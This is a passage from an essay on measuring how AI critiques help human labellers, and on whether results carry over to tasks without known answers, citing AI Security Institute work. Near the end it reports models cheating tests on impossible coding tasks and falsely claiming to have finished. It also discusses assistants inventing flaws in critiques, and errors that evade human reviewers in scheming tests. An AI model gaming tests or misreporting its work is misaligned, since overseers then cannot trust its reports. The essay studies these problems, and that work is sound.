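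The problem is at least smaller, because experts would have to judge a few hundred final answers instead of every label and could spend far longer on each. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a way to reduce the work further. An AI model rates every answer, experts rate a random sample, and the experimenter uses the differences between the AI's and experts' ratings of that sample to correct the AI's average. If the AI's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts' ratings, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 AI ratings give the same precision as 200 expert ratings alone. Because the sample is random, the correction is valid even if the AI is biased. But the method treats the experts' ratings as correct, so it can't fix the experts' mistakes.

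### From tasks with answers to tasks without

Developers will probably measure the benefit of AI help on tasks they can check and assume that it carries over to the rest. That assumption is safe only if the help keeps working as tasks get harder, the assistant's mistakes remain the kind that labellers can catch, and the assistant is just as honest when nobody can check its claims.

A trend across several levels of difficulty can test the assumption about difficulty, but a single measurement doesn't. Suppose assisted labellers accept the assistant's verdict whenever it is right and catch some of its errors when it is wrong. In this invented example, answers are known for the first three levels but not for the fourth.

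| Level | People alone | AI alone | AI errors that people catch | People with help | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 50% | 97.5% | 12.5 points |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 40% | 94% | 19 points |
| 3 | 65% | 80% | 25% | 85% | 20 points |
| 4 (answers unknown) | 57% | 65% | 10% | 68.5% | 11.5 points |

An experimenter who looked only at uplift would see it rise across the first three levels and might expect 20 points or more at the fourth. The middle columns are a better warning, because the assistant's accuracy and the share of its errors that people catch both fall from the start. Uplift rises at first only because people's accuracy falls faster without the assistant than with it.

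The experimenter also has to place the uncheckable tasks on the scale of difficulty without knowing their answers. Experts' working time or how often they disagree could measure difficulty, but a task can take experts a week for reasons that have little to do with how easily an assistant misleads people. The experimenter can test the scale by hiding the answers for the hardest checkable level, predicting the results there from the easier levels, and then using the answers to check the prediction. Each successful prediction makes extrapolating to the next level more credible, but can't guarantee that the pattern continues.

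In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why tasks that can't be checked may differ from checkable ones in more than difficulty. They discuss plans to have AI systems do the research meant to keep later AI systems safe. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

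Most checkable tasks are well defined, so an assistant that helps with them may not help with tasks that need more judgment. For example, an assistant that helps labellers find an arithmetic error in a safety study may not help them notice that the study measured the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training an AI system to predict the results of honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design good tests. The training can be no better than the existing tests, and measuring whether the skill carries over to design requires some other way of judging the new tests.

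They also expect the kinds of errors to change. A model trained on human approval learns to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that people miss. Some may be mistakes that a person would hardly ever make. Their example is an AI doing research that tests whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model. Reviewers looking for human errors may not think to check the file's name.

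Correlated errors make combined results less reliable. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same theory of how the system works, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong may be 20%.

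Measurements of label accuracy have the same weakness. Suppose an experiment finds that assisted labellers are right on 90% of 1,000 pairs, with 100 pairs from each of ten topics. If mistakes are independent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. But an assistant that is wrong about a topic may mislead labellers on most of the pairs about it. If mistakes within a topic have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 pairs give only as much information as about 20 independent ones, and the margin is about 13 points. An uncheckable task may be, in effect, a single new topic on which the assistant is either almost always right or almost always wrong.

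The assistant's incentives may change too. Developers can penalise false critiques during training when tasks are checkable, but otherwise they can only reward critiques that people find convincing. Bowkis and colleagues report that misbehaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. They cite company evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Writing critiques is different from writing code, but an assistant that has to produce a critique and finds no real flaw has a comparable reason to invent one.

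There is still a reasonable case for extrapolating from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. A labeller can confirm a particular flaw in someone's reasoning without knowing the right answer. If a critique points out that a research plan contradicts itself on two pages, the labeller can compare those pages even if nobody knows whether the plan would work. Help with checks like this could well carry over to tasks without known answers.

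In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues propose supervising advanced AI by training a model to break complex tasks into parts that people can judge. Their approach depends on a hypothesis they call part-to-complete generalization, which holds that if the solutions to the parts are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too. They say researchers need to measure this generalization. Bowkis and colleagues agree that breaking up a task is useful when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but point out that some parts will still call for difficult judgements, such as how much a self-contradiction in a plan matters to the plan as a whole.

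Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest where a mistake would be discovered too late to correct. They accept that science has usually corrected its errors through repeated testing, and that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, where they think people can give reliable feedback. For most everyday chatbot answers, users will tell a developer who extrapolates wrongly, and the developer can collect new labels. There may be no second attempt after wrongly judging that a powerful AI system is safe to release. The same trend across difficulty levels could therefore be good enough evidence for using critiques in ordinary labelling but far too weak for relying on them in safety decisions.

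Experimenters can also extrapolate less by testing AI assistance on fuzzy tasks that do have answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest sandwiching on judgement-laden tasks that are easy for specialists to assess but not for other people. They also suggest a contest in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss even with AI help.

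Another of their suggestions uses research finished after the assistant's training data ended. The assistant can't have memorised the outcome, and labellers who haven't read the results are in much the same position as people judging an open question. An experimenter could show them two plans that different teams had proposed for the same problem, with or without critiques, ask which would work better, and compare their choices with what happened. Only plans that somebody carried out would qualify, and those are probably more conventional than the ones that were rejected. But because the outcome wouldn't depend on expert opinion, the comparison could show whether help improves judgement even where the experts of the day were wrong.
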